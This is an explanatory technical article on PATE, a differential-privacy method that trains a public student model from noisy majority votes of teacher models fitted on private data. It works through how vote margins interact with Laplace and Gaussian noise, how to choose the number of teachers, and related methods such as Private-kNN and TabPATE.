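# Why a majority vote among teacher models withstands differential privacy noise: PATE, vote margins and their limits

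## How teachers vote and where the noise goes in

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) trains a machine-learning model on sensitive records, such as medical histories or private photographs, so that the finished model reveals very little about any single record. It relies on differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much one record can influence what a computation publishes. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) introduced PATE for classifiers, which are models that sort an input, such as an image or a patient's chart, into one of a fixed set of classes. Differential privacy is older than PATE, and large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed it, according to NIST, the American standards agency.

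The method addresses the problem that models memorise their training data. Papernot and Goodfellow (2018), in *Privacy and machine learning*, give the example of a hospital that wants its model to learn that smokers are more prone to heart disease, but not that Jane Smith has heart disease. Ordinary training does not separate the two. In 2015 Matt Fredrikson and colleagues reconstructed individual faces from a vision model's training set using only the probabilities the model returned. Removing names from the data beforehand offers limited protection. Researchers re-identified people in Netflix's anonymised film-ratings dataset by matching it against public ratings on the Internet Movie Database.

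### From private records to a public model

Suppose a hospital network holds 100,000 diagnosed scans. PATE first splits them into n non-overlapping parts, say 100 parts of 1,000 scans each, so Jane Smith's scan is in exactly one part. The network then trains one model, called a teacher, on each part. It can use any training method, and the teachers can be different kinds of model. The network never releases the teachers.

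Next comes a public input: a scan with no diagnosis attached, from a source that needs no protection. Each teacher looks at it and names one class. The vote count of a class is the number of teachers that chose it, written n_j(x) for class j and input x. The network draws a separate random number for every class, adds it to that class's vote count, and releases the class with the highest noisy total:

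f(x) = argmax_j { n_j(x) + Lap(1/γ) }

Here "argmax" means "the class j for which this is largest", and Lap(1/γ) is a random draw from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/γ, which is symmetric and sharply peaked around zero. The standard deviation of the draws is √2/γ, so a smaller γ means more noise and stronger privacy. (One sentence in the 2016 paper mistakenly ties strong privacy to a large γ, but the paper's privacy analysis is correct.) Papernot and colleagues used 250 teachers and γ = 0.05 in their main image experiments, so the noise added to each count had a standard deviation of about 28 votes. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) replaces the Laplace noise with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, because extreme draws are rarer under a Gaussian and so overturn a clear vote less often.

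PATE adds noise only to the vote counts. The teachers train without noise, and so does the student, the last model in the chain. The noisy vote is repeated for a fixed number of public inputs, and the student trains on those inputs and the resulting labels. Only the student is published.

PATE trains a student model, rather than letting the teachers answer users' questions through the noisy vote, for two reasons. Every noisy answer uses up some privacy, so an open service would eventually exhaust any limit its owner had set. The noise also protects only the released answers, and the teachers' internal parameters carry unprotected traces of the data, which makes them unsafe to hand over. In *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems*, Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues (2017) call an attacker who can inspect a model's internals a "white-box" threat. They aim to defend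 against this threat because a company that ships a model on people's devices cannot hide its parameters.

The student removes both obstacles. It is trained only on public inputs and noisy labels, so someone who inspects its parameters could recover at most those labels. Users can query it without limit and without further privacy loss, because computation that doesn't use the sensitive data again can't weaken a differential privacy guarantee. *A glossary of differential privacy terms* lists this property as "post-processing". Once the student is trained, the network can discard the teachers.

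### What differential privacy limits

The definition compares two datasets that differ in a single record. Such datasets are neighbours: the hospital's data as it stands, for instance, and the same data with Jane Smith's diagnosis switched from "healthy" to "cancer". A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

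Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an output that has a 10% chance on one dataset can have at most about an 11% chance on its neighbour, so an observer who sees that output learns almost nothing about which dataset produced it. With ε = 5, the output can be up to about 148 times as likely on one dataset as on the other, which is a much weaker guarantee. The term δ is a small allowance for breaching the ε limit; δ = 0.00001 allows a one-in-100,000 breach. Abadi and colleagues point out that such a breach harms privacy rather than accuracy. In principle, δ allows a procedure to reveal a few records outright.

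The sensitivity of a computation is the most its result can change between neighbouring databases. The number of cancer patients in a database has sensitivity 1, since editing one record changes the count by at most one. *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2011) restates the standard way to make a result ε-differentially private, which is to add Laplace noise whose scale is the sensitivity divided by ε. For the patient count at ε = 0.1, the noise has scale 10.

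Composition is the rule for combining the privacy losses of repeated releases. In its simplest form the losses add up, so t releases that each satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy together satisfy (tε, tδ)-differential privacy. A hundred labels at ε = 0.1 each therefore have a total ε of at most 10. Sharper accounting methods give a considerably lower bound, but releasing more labels never reduces the total privacy loss, so PATE fixes the number of labels in advance.

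### One record, one vote

Sensitivity is much harder to bound for a trained neural network than for a patient count, and nobody has a useful general bound on how far a network's parameters can move when one training record changes. PATE avoids needing such a bound because everything it publishes depends on each teacher only through its vote. The table shows how an invented ensemble of 100 teachers votes on two public scans before and after Jane Smith's record changes.

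| Public input | Jane's record | Healthy | Benign | Cancer | Margin | Winner without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | original | 90 | 4 | 6 | 84 | Healthy |
| Scan A | changed | 89 | 4 | 7 | 82 | Healthy |
| Scan B | original | 48 | 5 | 47 | 1 | Healthy |
| Scan B | changed | 47 | 5 | 48 | 1 | Cancer |

Only the teacher trained on Jane's part can behave differently after the change. The privacy analysis covers the worst case, in which editing a single record turns that teacher into an entirely different model. Even then, it casts only one vote. If that vote switches, one class loses a vote and another gains one, so the counts change by at most 2 in total. This is the sensitivity that the noise has to cover.

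The margin, meaning the leading class's vote count minus the runner-up's, can therefore change by at most 2, as it does for scan A. For scan B the margin is 1 in both rows, but the lead of "healthy" over "cancer" goes from +1 to −1, which is also a shift of 2. The same limit holds if every record in the teacher's part changes at once. If each teacher learns from one hospital's data, the guarantee therefore covers a whole hospital as well as a single patient.

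### Why the vote needs noise

Scan B also shows why a plain vote isn't private. Without noise, the published label is certain to be "healthy" on one dataset and "cancer" on its neighbour. For these probabilities, the definition requires 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ. Whatever the value of ε, this holds only if δ is 1, which gives no privacy. An attacker who knew how the other 99 teachers voted could work out the vote of Jane's teacher from the label.

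Differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so the vote needs noise even if near ties are rare. A plain vote on scan A would leak nothing, but the owner of the data cannot promise in advance that no public input will split the teachers evenly. In *Learning Privately from Multiparty Data*, Hamm, Cao and Belkin (2016) describe an extreme case in which all the voters but one are exactly tied on every public input. The last voter then decides every label, and replacing it with its opposite reverses every training label and produces a completely different final model. They concede that this may be unlikely in practice, but differential privacy still requires enough noise to cover it.

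Random noise added to the vote counts helps hide the effect of one person's record on the result. In Papernot and Goodfellow's example, three of four teachers vote "healthy" and one votes "cancer". A change in Jane's record then switches one teacher's vote, which makes the count 2–2. With Laplace noise of scale 20, "healthy" wins about 52.5% of the time before the change and 50% after it, so an observer who sees the label "cancer" can infer almost nothing about Jane.

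With four teachers, the large amount of noise that provides this protection also makes the label nearly random, and a student can't learn from random labels. PATE works only because large ensembles often produce votes like the one on scan A, where the wide margin makes the noise unlikely to change the winning label and also reduces the privacy loss.

When the leading class is more than 80 votes ahead, noise has to close that gap to change the winner, so the noisy vote nearly always returns the class that most teachers chose. If the teachers share a mistake, the noisy vote will usually return that mistake too. Papernot and Goodfellow trust the vote because models that agree after learning from separate data have probably found a general pattern. Papernot and colleagues (2018) also treat agreement as a sign that a label is likely to be correct.

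A wide margin also means that the label reveals little about any one record. If changing Jane's record moves the margin from 84 to 82, the chance that "healthy" wins barely changes. Abadi and colleagues give the example of a picture of a cat: if 100 independently trained models all call it a cat, the answer probably doesn't depend on any particular training picture. In the formal analysis, the privacy loss for a label, computed from the actual votes, shrinks as the margin grows. Accuracy and privacy usually conflict in this field, but they improve together on inputs where the teachers agree.

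### The work before PATE

Splitting sensitive data, computing on each piece and combining the results was an established technique by 2016. Nissim and colleagues presented it in 2007 as "sample and aggregate", a way to release quantities whose sensitivity is hard to calculate, such as cluster centres. Their procedure computes the quantity on many small random samples, combines the answers with a rule that limits the effect of outliers, and adds noise to the result. The samples can overlap, so one record may appear in several, whereas PATE partitions the data so that each record appears in only one part.

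Pathak, Rane and Raj (2010), in *Multiparty Differential Privacy via Aggregation of Locally Trained Classifiers*, applied that framework to organisations that would not share data with one another. Each organisation trained its own logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. A cryptographic protocol then averaged the models' weights and added Laplace noise, without a trusted third party. The 2016 PATE paper mistakenly describes the setup as relying on one. Averaging weights makes sense only when all the models have the same numerical form, which excludes decision trees and mixtures of model types.

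Hamm and colleagues came closest to PATE. In their method, a trusted party collects classifiers of any type, uses them to label public data, and trains one global classifier on the result. Because majority voting was so sensitive to a single vote, they replaced the winning label with the fraction of classifiers voting each way, which one of M voters can shift by only 1/M. They added the noise to the weights of the final classifier. As a result, the privacy term in their error bound shrinks as 1/M² instead of staying constant however many parties take part. The proof requires a linear final classifier with a convex loss function (roughly, a training objective with no false minima), which rules out deep networks.

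Hamm and colleagues had also considered a noisy vote of the kind PATE uses, but dismissed it because the noise would have to grow in proportion to the number of queries. Papernot and colleagues used the noisy vote and limited the number of queries. Their student asks for a small, fixed number of labels, as few as 100 for the handwritten digits of the MNIST benchmark, and receives only the top class for each, never the vote counts or fractions. Their accounting also counts less privacy loss for labels with a wide vote margin. Since the privacy comes from the noisy vote and not from noise in the student's weights, the student can be any kind of model, including a deep network. PATE still needs public unlabelled data that resembles the private data, as does the method of Hamm and colleagues, whereas methods that add noise during training do not.

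## Working out how much noise a vote can take

More noise gives stronger privacy, so the data owner wants to add as much as possible without changing the label too often. This means controlling the flip probability q, the probability that noise makes a class other than the leading one win. It depends only on the leading class's margin over each other class and on the scale and shape of the noise.

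### Laplace noise

A rival class that trails the leading class by Δ votes overtakes it when the rival's noise draw exceeds the leader's by more than Δ. The noise has scale 1/γ, so dividing everything by that scale makes the probability of overtaking equal to the probability that the difference between two Laplace draws of scale 1 exceeds γΔ.

A Laplace draw of scale 1 has the same distribution as one exponential waiting time minus another, each with mean 1. The difference between two Laplace draws therefore behaves like the sum of two waiting times minus the sum of two others. In their 2016 paper Papernot and colleagues use this fact to derive the density of the difference, which at a value x is (1 + |x|) / (4e^|x|). Integrating that density from γΔ upwards gives

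Pr[rival overtakes] = (2 + γΔ) / (4 · exp(γΔ)).

At Δ = 0 the formula gives one half, which is correct for a tie. At wide margins the exponential dominates, so each additional 1/γ votes of margin divides the probability by a little less than 2.7.

Summing this probability over all the rivals gives an upper bound on q. The sum can exceed q because it counts a draw twice when two rivals both overtake the leader. With only two classes there is one rival, so the bound is exact.

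The 2016 experiments used 250 teachers and γ = 0.05, which is a noise scale of 20 votes. The formula then gives:

| Margin over the rival (votes) | γΔ | Probability that this rival overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.092 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.012 |
| 150 | 7.5 | 0.0013 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.00014 |

Suppose 200 of the 250 teachers read a handwritten digit as a 7 and the other 50 read it as a 1. Then "7" leads "1" by 150 votes and each of the other eight digits by 200. The chance that noise puts a wrong digit ahead of "7" is at most about 0.0013 for "1" and 0.00014 for each of the other eight. These add up to 0.0013 + 8 × 0.00014, or about 0.0024, so the noisy vote returns "7" at least 99.7% of the time. Together, the eight empty classes add almost as much risk as the runner-up, since a class with no votes still receives noise.

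A margin of 150 is realistic for easy image tasks. On MNIST and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, Papernot and colleagues found an average margin above 60% of the teachers, which is 150 votes when there are 250 teachers. But flips are more common than that average suggests, because some votes are much closer. Two inputs with margins of 250 and 50 also average 150, but their mean probability of losing to a single rival is 0.046, about 35 times the figure in the table for 150. Most flips therefore happen on a minority of narrow votes. The noisy vote of 250 teachers matched the true label on 93.18% of MNIST test images and 87.79% of SVHN ones. The errors include both flips and cases where the teachers' top choice was already wrong.

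With only ten teachers, this noise usually changes the label even when they all agree. Their margin is 10, so any one rival class overtakes their choice 38% of the time. With ten classes there are nine rivals, and adding up their probabilities gives 3.4, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. Integrating over the noise on the leader's count gives the exact probability that the unanimous choice wins, which is about 16%. A label picked at random would be right 10% of the time.

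### More teachers, same noise

One record can change only one teacher's vote, so the noise needed for a given privacy level does not depend on the number of teachers. With Laplace noise of scale 1/γ, each label satisfies (2γ, 0)-differential privacy, so a scale of 20 gives ε = 0.1 per label whether there are 10 teachers or 10,000.

The margin grows with the number of teachers. In the table below, the noise scale stays at 20 and the leading class is assumed to beat one rival by 60% of the votes.

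| Teachers | Margin (votes) | Probability that the rival overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.062 |
| 250 | 150 | 0.0013 |
| 500 | 300 | 0.0000013 |

An owner who adds teachers can keep the noise scale fixed and get more reliable labels, or raise it in proportion to the number of teachers and get stronger privacy. A thousand teachers with a noise scale of 80 have the same flip probability as 250 teachers with a scale of 20, but the bound on ε per label falls from 0.1 to 0.025. Both options require the teachers to agree as often as before, which they no longer do once each has too little data to learn from.

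The bound of 2γ per label grows with γ, so the 2016 paper is mistaken when it links strong privacy to a large γ. Papernot and colleagues make a related mistake in an appendix on census and hospital records, where they give the "scale" of the Laplace noise as 0.05. That number must be γ, because noise with a scale of 0.05 votes would hide almost nothing and the bound per label would be ε = 40.

### Gaussian noise

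The derivation for Gaussian noise is shorter. The difference between two independent Gaussian draws of standard deviation σ is itself Gaussian, with standard deviation √2·σ. The probability that it exceeds Δ is

Pr[rival overtakes] = ½ · erfc(Δ / 2σ),

where erfc, the complementary error function, is a standard function for the tail of a Gaussian. In their 2018 paper Papernot and colleagues state this result as a proposition and, as with Laplace noise, sum it over the rivals to bound q.

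The tail of a Gaussian falls exponentially with the square of the distance, so a wide margin protects the label much better than it does under Laplace noise. The 2018 paper overstates this advantage. At a margin of 4σ, it puts the flip probability near 10⁻⁷ with Gaussian noise and at 0.018 with Laplace noise. It gets the Gaussian figure by treating the probability as exp(−x²), where x is the margin divided by σ. But the paper's own proposition divides the margin by 2σ before squaring, so the probability falls roughly as exp(−x²/4). The correct values at 4σ are 0.0023 for Gaussian noise and 0.027 for Laplace noise.

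| Margin ÷ noise scale | Laplace noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.079 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.0023 |
| 8 | 0.00084 | 0.0000000077 |

At a margin of four noise scales, Gaussian noise is about 12 times less likely than Laplace noise to flip the label. That advantage is useful but far smaller than the factor of more than 100,000 that the 2018 text implies. The advantage reaches that size at a margin of eight noise scales. The Gaussian flip probability reaches 10⁻⁷ at a margin of about 7.3σ.

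The table slightly favours Gaussian noise, because Laplace noise of scale σ has a standard deviation of 1.41σ. With equal standard deviations, the Laplace figure for a margin of 4σ drops to 0.0067, and at 2σ Laplace noise is slightly safer than Gaussian (0.071 against 0.079). Gaussian noise is clearly safer on wide margins.

The formulas also work backwards, from a margin to the noise it can take. Suppose every rival trails by 150 votes and the owner accepts a total flip probability of 1%. The largest permissible noise is then:

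| Number of classes | Laplace scale 1/γ | Gaussian σ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | 46 |
| 10 | 20 | 35 |
| 150 | 14 | 28 |

With more classes, there are more chances for a wrong answer to get a large noise draw. Going from 2 classes to 150 cuts the tolerable Laplace noise by about half and the tolerable Gaussian noise by about 40%. These limits concern only accuracy. A Laplace scale of 20 and a Gaussian σ of 20 don't give the same privacy, so the table alone isn't enough to choose between the two kinds of noise.

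### Laplace against Gaussian in experiments

To compare the kinds of noise on a hard task, Papernot and colleagues used Glyph, a set of character images drawn from more than 500,000 computer fonts. It has 150 classes, some about five times as common as others, and at least 10% of the images are mislabeled. The team split about 65 million training images among 1,000 teachers. They then ran the vote with each kind of noise at a range of scales, compared the resulting labels with the dataset's labels, and computed the total ε for 4,000 labels at δ = 10⁻⁸.

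Gaussian noise gave a lower ε than Laplace noise at any given label accuracy. The team also varied the ensemble from 100 to 5,000 teachers and found that larger ensembles improved the trade-off between privacy and accuracy because they tolerated a larger σ. They conclude that switching from Laplace to Gaussian noise was essential on Glyph because of the number of classes, which fits the last table. However, the ε values are upper bounds from a separate analysis of each type of noise. If the Laplace analysis is looser, part of the gap comes from the accounting and not from the votes.

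Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian*, ran a broader test and found a much smaller difference between the two kinds of noise. They studied the generalised Gaussian family, whose density falls off as exp(−|x|^p). Setting p = 1 gives Laplace noise and p = 2 gives Gaussian noise. They took the votes that the 250 teachers from 2016 cast on MNIST and SVHN, 10,000 sets of counts for each dataset, and tried 20 values of p between 1 and 4. At equal privacy, every value from 1 to about 2.5 gave roughly the same label accuracy, and higher values did slightly worse.

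That result covers an easy case, because MNIST and SVHN have ten classes and mostly wide margins, and the noise was light. The study's scale parameter, which for Laplace noise is the ordinary scale, was at most 7, compared with 20 in the original experiments. With Laplace noise at a scale of 7, a class 50 votes behind overtakes the leader less than 0.2% of the time, so only the closest votes could show any difference between the types of noise.

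Rinberg and colleagues also simulated harder votes, in which 1,000 voters split so that the runner-up came within 0.1% to 20% of the leader's total. They counted how often the noisy vote returned the class that would have won without noise. With two classes the power made little difference, though Gaussian noise beat Laplace noise and a power slightly below 2 did best. With 25 classes the power mattered more, and the best value was closer to 2. This agrees with the Glyph result that the Gaussian's advantage grows with the number of classes.

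The study's privacy proof assumes that one extra record can add a vote to a class but never take one away. In PATE, a changed record can do both by moving a teacher's vote from one class to another, so the ε for a given amount of noise is higher than the proof implies. The correction is about a factor of 2 for Laplace noise and 1.4 for Gaussian noise, and it would not turn the comparison in Laplace's favour.

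Gaussian noise is usually chosen for its thin tails, but whether they are thinner than those of Laplace noise at equal privacy depends on how many labels the owner releases. To publish a single count with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Laplace noise needs a scale of 1, while the textbook formula for Gaussian noise requires a σ of about 4.8. When Rinberg and colleagues compared noise distributions with equal privacy for a single release, Laplace had the lightest tail. In other settings, some of the distributions they compared had lighter tails than both Laplace and Gaussian noise. PATE releases hundreds or thousands of labels, so a comparison based on one release is a poor guide to which noise suits it.

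Gaussian noise is the sensible default for most purposes because it matched Laplace noise on the easy tasks and beat it when there were many classes. An owner with ten classes and wide margins loses little by using Laplace noise, which is simpler to analyze.

### The margin that any private vote needs

Another rule for choosing the winner might need a smaller margin than the noisy vote does. Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on how much smaller that margin can be in *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting*. They define the margin as the smallest number of voters who would have to change their votes to change the winner. Moving one voter from the leader to the runner-up closes the gap by two, so a lead of Δ votes corresponds to a margin of about Δ/2 voters.

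The positive result uses the exponential mechanism, a standard procedure that picks an outcome at random, favouring those with better scores. With m classes, it returns the true winner with probability at least 1 − p whenever the margin is at least 2·ln((m + 1)/p)/ε + 1 voters. The negative result is that no rule satisfying ε-differential privacy with δ = 0 can be that reliable on every vote if its required margin is below about ln(0.4m/p)/(2ε) voters. Both expressions grow as ln(m/p)/ε, so a margin of that order is both sufficient and necessary when δ = 0.

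For ten classes, ε = 0.1 and a 1% failure probability, the lower limit is 29 voters, a lead of about 56 votes. The guarantee for the exponential mechanism requires 142 voters, a lead of 282 votes, which is more than an ensemble of 250 can produce. Barthe and colleagues proved a general bound for Laplace noise in 2016, which *Deciding Accuracy of Differential Privacy Schemes* (2020) restates. With probability 1 − p, the released class trails the true leader by less than (4/ε)·ln(m/p) votes, which is 276 here and hardly better than 282. The sum over rivals derived above requires a lead of only 154 votes, so it is the better tool for setting the noise. It puts the ordinary noisy vote within a factor of three of the theoretical limit.

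The proof of the lower limit also shows why ten teachers are too few. With ten classes, there are ten possible elections in which all ten teachers vote for the same class. Suppose a rule returns the unanimous choice with probability 1 − p in each of them, so that p is its probability of error. In the first election, the other nine classes share a probability of at most p, so at least one of them has a probability of p/9 or less. Changing all ten votes makes that class the unanimous choice, and the rule must then return it with probability 1 − p. Differential privacy with ε = 0.1 lets ten changes multiply a probability by at most e^(10 × 0.1), or about 2.72. Therefore 1 − p ≤ 2.72 · p/9, and p is at least about 0.77.

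No rule with this privacy guarantee can therefore ensure the right label more than 23% of the time when ten teachers vote unanimously among ten classes. Laplace noise achieves 16%. Changing the noise or the voting rule would add at most about seven percentage points, so a larger improvement requires more teachers or a weaker guarantee.

These results require a trusted party that counts the votes before adding noise. Hillebrand and colleagues show that if every teacher had to randomise its own vote before sending it, the necessary margin would grow roughly with the square root of the number of voters, instead of staying fixed.

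The lower limit also assumes δ = 0, but the standard analyses of Gaussian noise only give guarantees with a positive δ. Lebensold, Precup and Balle (2024) prove in *On the Privacy of Selection Mechanisms with Gaussian Noise* that picking the largest of several bounded quantities after adding Gaussian noise satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0. Vote counts are bounded, since each lies between zero and the number of teachers. The lower limit on the margin therefore applies to Gaussian noise too, at whatever ε their bound gives for an ensemble.

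## Choosing the number of teachers

Adding teachers widens the vote margin without requiring more noise, but the number of records is fixed. Each of n teachers trains on 1/n of the records, and a model trained on less data makes more mistakes. The data owner has to find the point at which extra votes no longer make up for each teacher's lower accuracy.

### A simple model of the margin

Suppose every teacher is right with probability a, the teachers err independently, and wrong answers spread evenly over the other m − 1 classes. The correct class then collects n·a votes on average, and each wrong class collects n(1 − a)/(m − 1). The expected lead over any one wrong class is

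expected margin = n · (a − (1 − a)/(m − 1)).

If 250 teachers are each 84% accurate on ten classes and their errors are spread evenly, the correct class gets about 210 votes and each wrong class about 4, a margin of about 206. The actual margin is a few votes smaller because the runner-up is the wrong class with the most votes, which gets more than the average.

In this model, adding teachers almost always raises the expected margin. Going from 250 to 500 teachers raises it unless their accuracy falls from 84% to below 47%. Even at 47%, the right answer would nearly always win, because each wrong class would get only about 6% of the votes. A data owner who relied on the formula would keep splitting the data long after the individual teachers had become poor classifiers.

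Real ensembles break all three assumptions. Some images are harder than others, so no single value of a fits them all. Teachers with the same design and similar data tend to fail on the same images. Their wrong answers also cluster. For example, a sloppy 4 gets votes for 9 but hardly any for 0. The table compares two invented ensembles of 250 teachers, both 84% accurate on average. Every image is equally hard for the first ensemble, while a tenth of the second's images resemble a different class.

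| Ensemble | Share of images | Votes for the right class | Votes for the top wrong class | Margin (votes) | Winner without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal difficulty | 100% | 84% | 2% | 206 | Right |
| Mixed, easy images | 90% | 90% | 1% | 222 | Right |
| Mixed, hard images | 10% | 30% | 55% | 62 | Wrong |

Both ensembles have a mean margin of 206 votes, but the vote is always right in one and wrong on a tenth of the images in the other. Adding teachers of the same quality would only make those wrong answers win more reliably.

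### Ten, 100 and 250 teachers on MNIST and SVHN

In their 2016 experiments, Papernot and colleagues trained ensembles of 10, 100 and 250 teachers on each dataset and tried Laplace noise scales from 1 to 100 votes. Labels stayed accurate under heavy noise only with the larger ensembles, largely because the margin cannot exceed the number of teachers. Noise of scale 20 usually overturns even a unanimous vote of 10 teachers, but does so only about 7% of the time with 100 teachers and about 0.01% of the time with 250.

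Splitting the data 250 ways left each teacher with about 240 images on MNIST and 2,400 on SVHN. The last row of the table gives the simple model's prediction for the noisy vote.

| | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all the data | 99.18% | 92.8% |
| Average single teacher | 83.86% | 83.18% |
| Noisy vote of 250 teachers, scale 20 | 93.18% | 87.79% |
| Noisy vote predicted by the simple model | 99.9% | 99.9% |

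Splitting the training data lowered the teachers' accuracy by 15 percentage points on MNIST and ten on SVHN. The vote recovered about nine of those points on MNIST and fewer than five on SVHN. The simple model predicts almost none of the remaining errors.

The noisy vote was wrong on 6.8% of MNIST images and 12.2% of SVHN images. Even if the top class led each of the other nine by only 150 votes on every image, which is below the mean margin, noise would change at most 1.2% of the labels. Most of the errors must therefore come from images with much smaller margins or from majorities that were wrong before noise was added.

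The same paper's results allow a rough division between the two causes. The student was more accurate than even the noise-free vote, and its best accuracy on SVHN was 90.66%. The noise-free vote was therefore wrong on more than 9.3% of SVHN images, which is at least three quarters of the noisy vote's error rate. The student reached 98% on MNIST, so by the same reasoning noise caused at most 4.8 of the 6.8 points of error there. These figures are estimates because the team scored the students on only part of the test images, but they suggest that a larger ensemble might have helped on MNIST, whereas SVHN mainly needed better teachers.

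### Checking the distribution of margins

A mean margin can hide both kinds of error, so the owner should check each input's margin separately. With a set of labelled test inputs, the owner can compute each margin, apply the flip formula to it, and sort the inputs into three groups: right with a wide margin, narrow, and wrong with a wide margin. More votes can help the narrow group, but nothing in the voting step can correct the inputs that are wrong with a wide margin.

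In their 2018 paper, Papernot and colleagues plotted the distribution of votes for the leading class on 25,000 inputs from Glyph, a character dataset with 150 classes, using 5,000 teachers. On many inputs more than 4,000 teachers agreed, but on many others the leading class got between 2,500 and 3,500 votes.

The leading class's vote count also limits how small the margin can be. If the leading class has L of n votes, the runner-up has at most n − L, so the margin is at least 2L − n. With 5,000 teachers, a leading count of 4,000 guarantees a margin of at least 3,000 votes, but with a count of 2,500 the margin could be zero, since another class could have the other 2,500.

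### Up to 5,000 teachers on Glyph

Glyph is large enough to test splitting the data among thousands of teachers. Each teacher had 650,000 training images in an ensemble of 100 and 13,000 in an ensemble of 5,000. The team used 5,000 teachers for all its Glyph students, but the best number may be higher, because adding teachers never hurt in the experiment. Even with 5,000 teachers, each had about 87 images per class on average, compared with 24 in the 250-teacher MNIST ensemble.

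*Private-kNN* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb that an owner who raises the noise in proportion to the number of teachers n can release roughly ε²n²/log(1/δ) labels. Five times as many teachers therefore allow about 25 times as many labels at the same ε, provided the teachers agree as often as before.

Training more teachers also takes more computation. Every Glyph teacher trained for 40,000 steps on batches of 100 images, so total work grew in proportion to n. The 5,000 teachers together processed 20 billion images, counting repeats.

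### When the data runs short

Most datasets are far smaller than Glyph. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, or 200 for each of 250 teachers. Zhu and colleagues put the accuracy of such teachers below 50%. Even after they pretrained each teacher on CIFAR-100, a related dataset, the combined vote's accuracy stayed below 50% at an ε far above 10, which requires little noise.

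That result contradicts the simple model. If 250 teachers were 45% accurate and erred independently, the right class would lead each rival by about 97 votes and win almost every time. The result also shows that no fixed number of images per teacher is enough for every task. MNIST teachers reached 84% accuracy with about 240 images each, because handwritten digits are much easier to tell apart than photographs of animals and vehicles.

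The number of people in a dataset can matter more than the number of records when choosing how many teachers to train. The private part of Market1501, a collection of pedestrian images, covers only 750 people. To keep the teachers independent, Zhu and colleagues gave all of a person's images to the same teacher. With 300 teachers, each had about 40 images of two people, and a single teacher was only 71% accurate.

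**Voting by neighbours.** Private-kNN, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, avoids splitting the data. For each public input it works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the private records, including each record with a fixed probability (15% on MNIST, 3% on SVHN).
2. Convert the input and the sampled records into numerical features, and find the k records closest to the input.
3. Let each of these neighbours vote for its own label.
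4. Add noise to the vote counts and release the winner, after a noisy check that enough neighbours agree.

Adding or removing one record changes at most one neighbour, so the vote counts change as little as they do in PATE. But k, the number of neighbours, can be large without weakening any voter, since there are no teachers to train. Sampling also reduces the privacy loss, because a record outside the sample can't affect the answer. PATE can't reduce its privacy loss this way, since its teachers have learned from their records before the first query arrives.

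The quality of the vote now depends on the features. Zhu and colleagues began with a handcrafted description of the edges in an image, which gave 82.5% correct labels on the SVHN inputs that passed the check. They trained a student on those labels and used its internal features for another round of voting, which gave 94.4%. On MNIST and SVHN, the final students matched or slightly beat PATE's at an ε of about 0.5. PATE's ε was 1.97 on MNIST and 4.96 on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, the student reached 70.8% at ε = 2.92.

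Neighbour voting can also use too many teachers. If the sample contains fewer than k records of the input's class, other classes fill the remaining places even when the features are perfect. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues drew about 6,000 of 30,000 private images, or about 600 per class, and used k = 300. With that k, a class with 50 records in the sample would lose almost every vote.

*"Private Prediction Strikes Back!" Private Kernelized Nearest Neighbors with Individual Rényi Filter* (2023) extends Private-kNN by tracking each record's privacy loss separately and dropping a record once its privacy budget is used up. This beat Private-kNN on four image and text tasks at ε between 0.5 and 2. *Auditing Private Prediction* (2024) ran Private-kNN on features from large pretrained image and language models, which removes the need to start from handcrafted features.

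A teacher that starts from a strong pretrained model needs fewer private records, so the same data can support more teachers. *TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) took this furthest, with tabular data. All its teachers use the same frozen model, TabPFN, which classifies a new row by comparing it with labelled rows supplied as input. Each teacher gets a different slice of the private rows as its labelled input and does no training.

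The paper tests the method on five tables of 748 to 5,404 rows. It reports an average balanced accuracy (guessing scores 50%) of 71.2% at ε = 10 and 55.6% at ε = 1, against 76.7% without privacy. Those averages do not match the paper's results for the separate tables, which average about 64% at ε = 10 for either version of the method, and 62% or 58% at ε = 1, depending on the version. These are still well above the 52% of a network trained with noise.

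Pretraining does not always make a small data set sufficient. On Adult Income, a census table with 48,842 rows, the method nearly matched the non-private accuracy of 78%. On Madelon, with 2,600 rows, accuracy fell from 91% to about 53%. A variant that queried the teachers with real records instead of synthetic ones did no better on Madelon, so the synthetic queries were probably not the main problem.

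Sharing one pretrained model among all the teachers also makes their errors more alike. The privacy guarantee still holds, because each private record reaches only one teacher, but a wide margin becomes weaker evidence that the label is right.

Pretraining helps PATE's competitors too. The survey *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) lists CIFAR-10 accuracies of 95% to 96.7% at ε = 1 for models pretrained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, and then fine-tuned on the private data with noisy training. Its entry for Private-kNN is the 70.8% from 2020. The comparison favours the newer methods, since Private-kNN had a much weaker pretrained model. An owner who has a strong pretrained model should still try noisy fine-tuning before building an ensemble.

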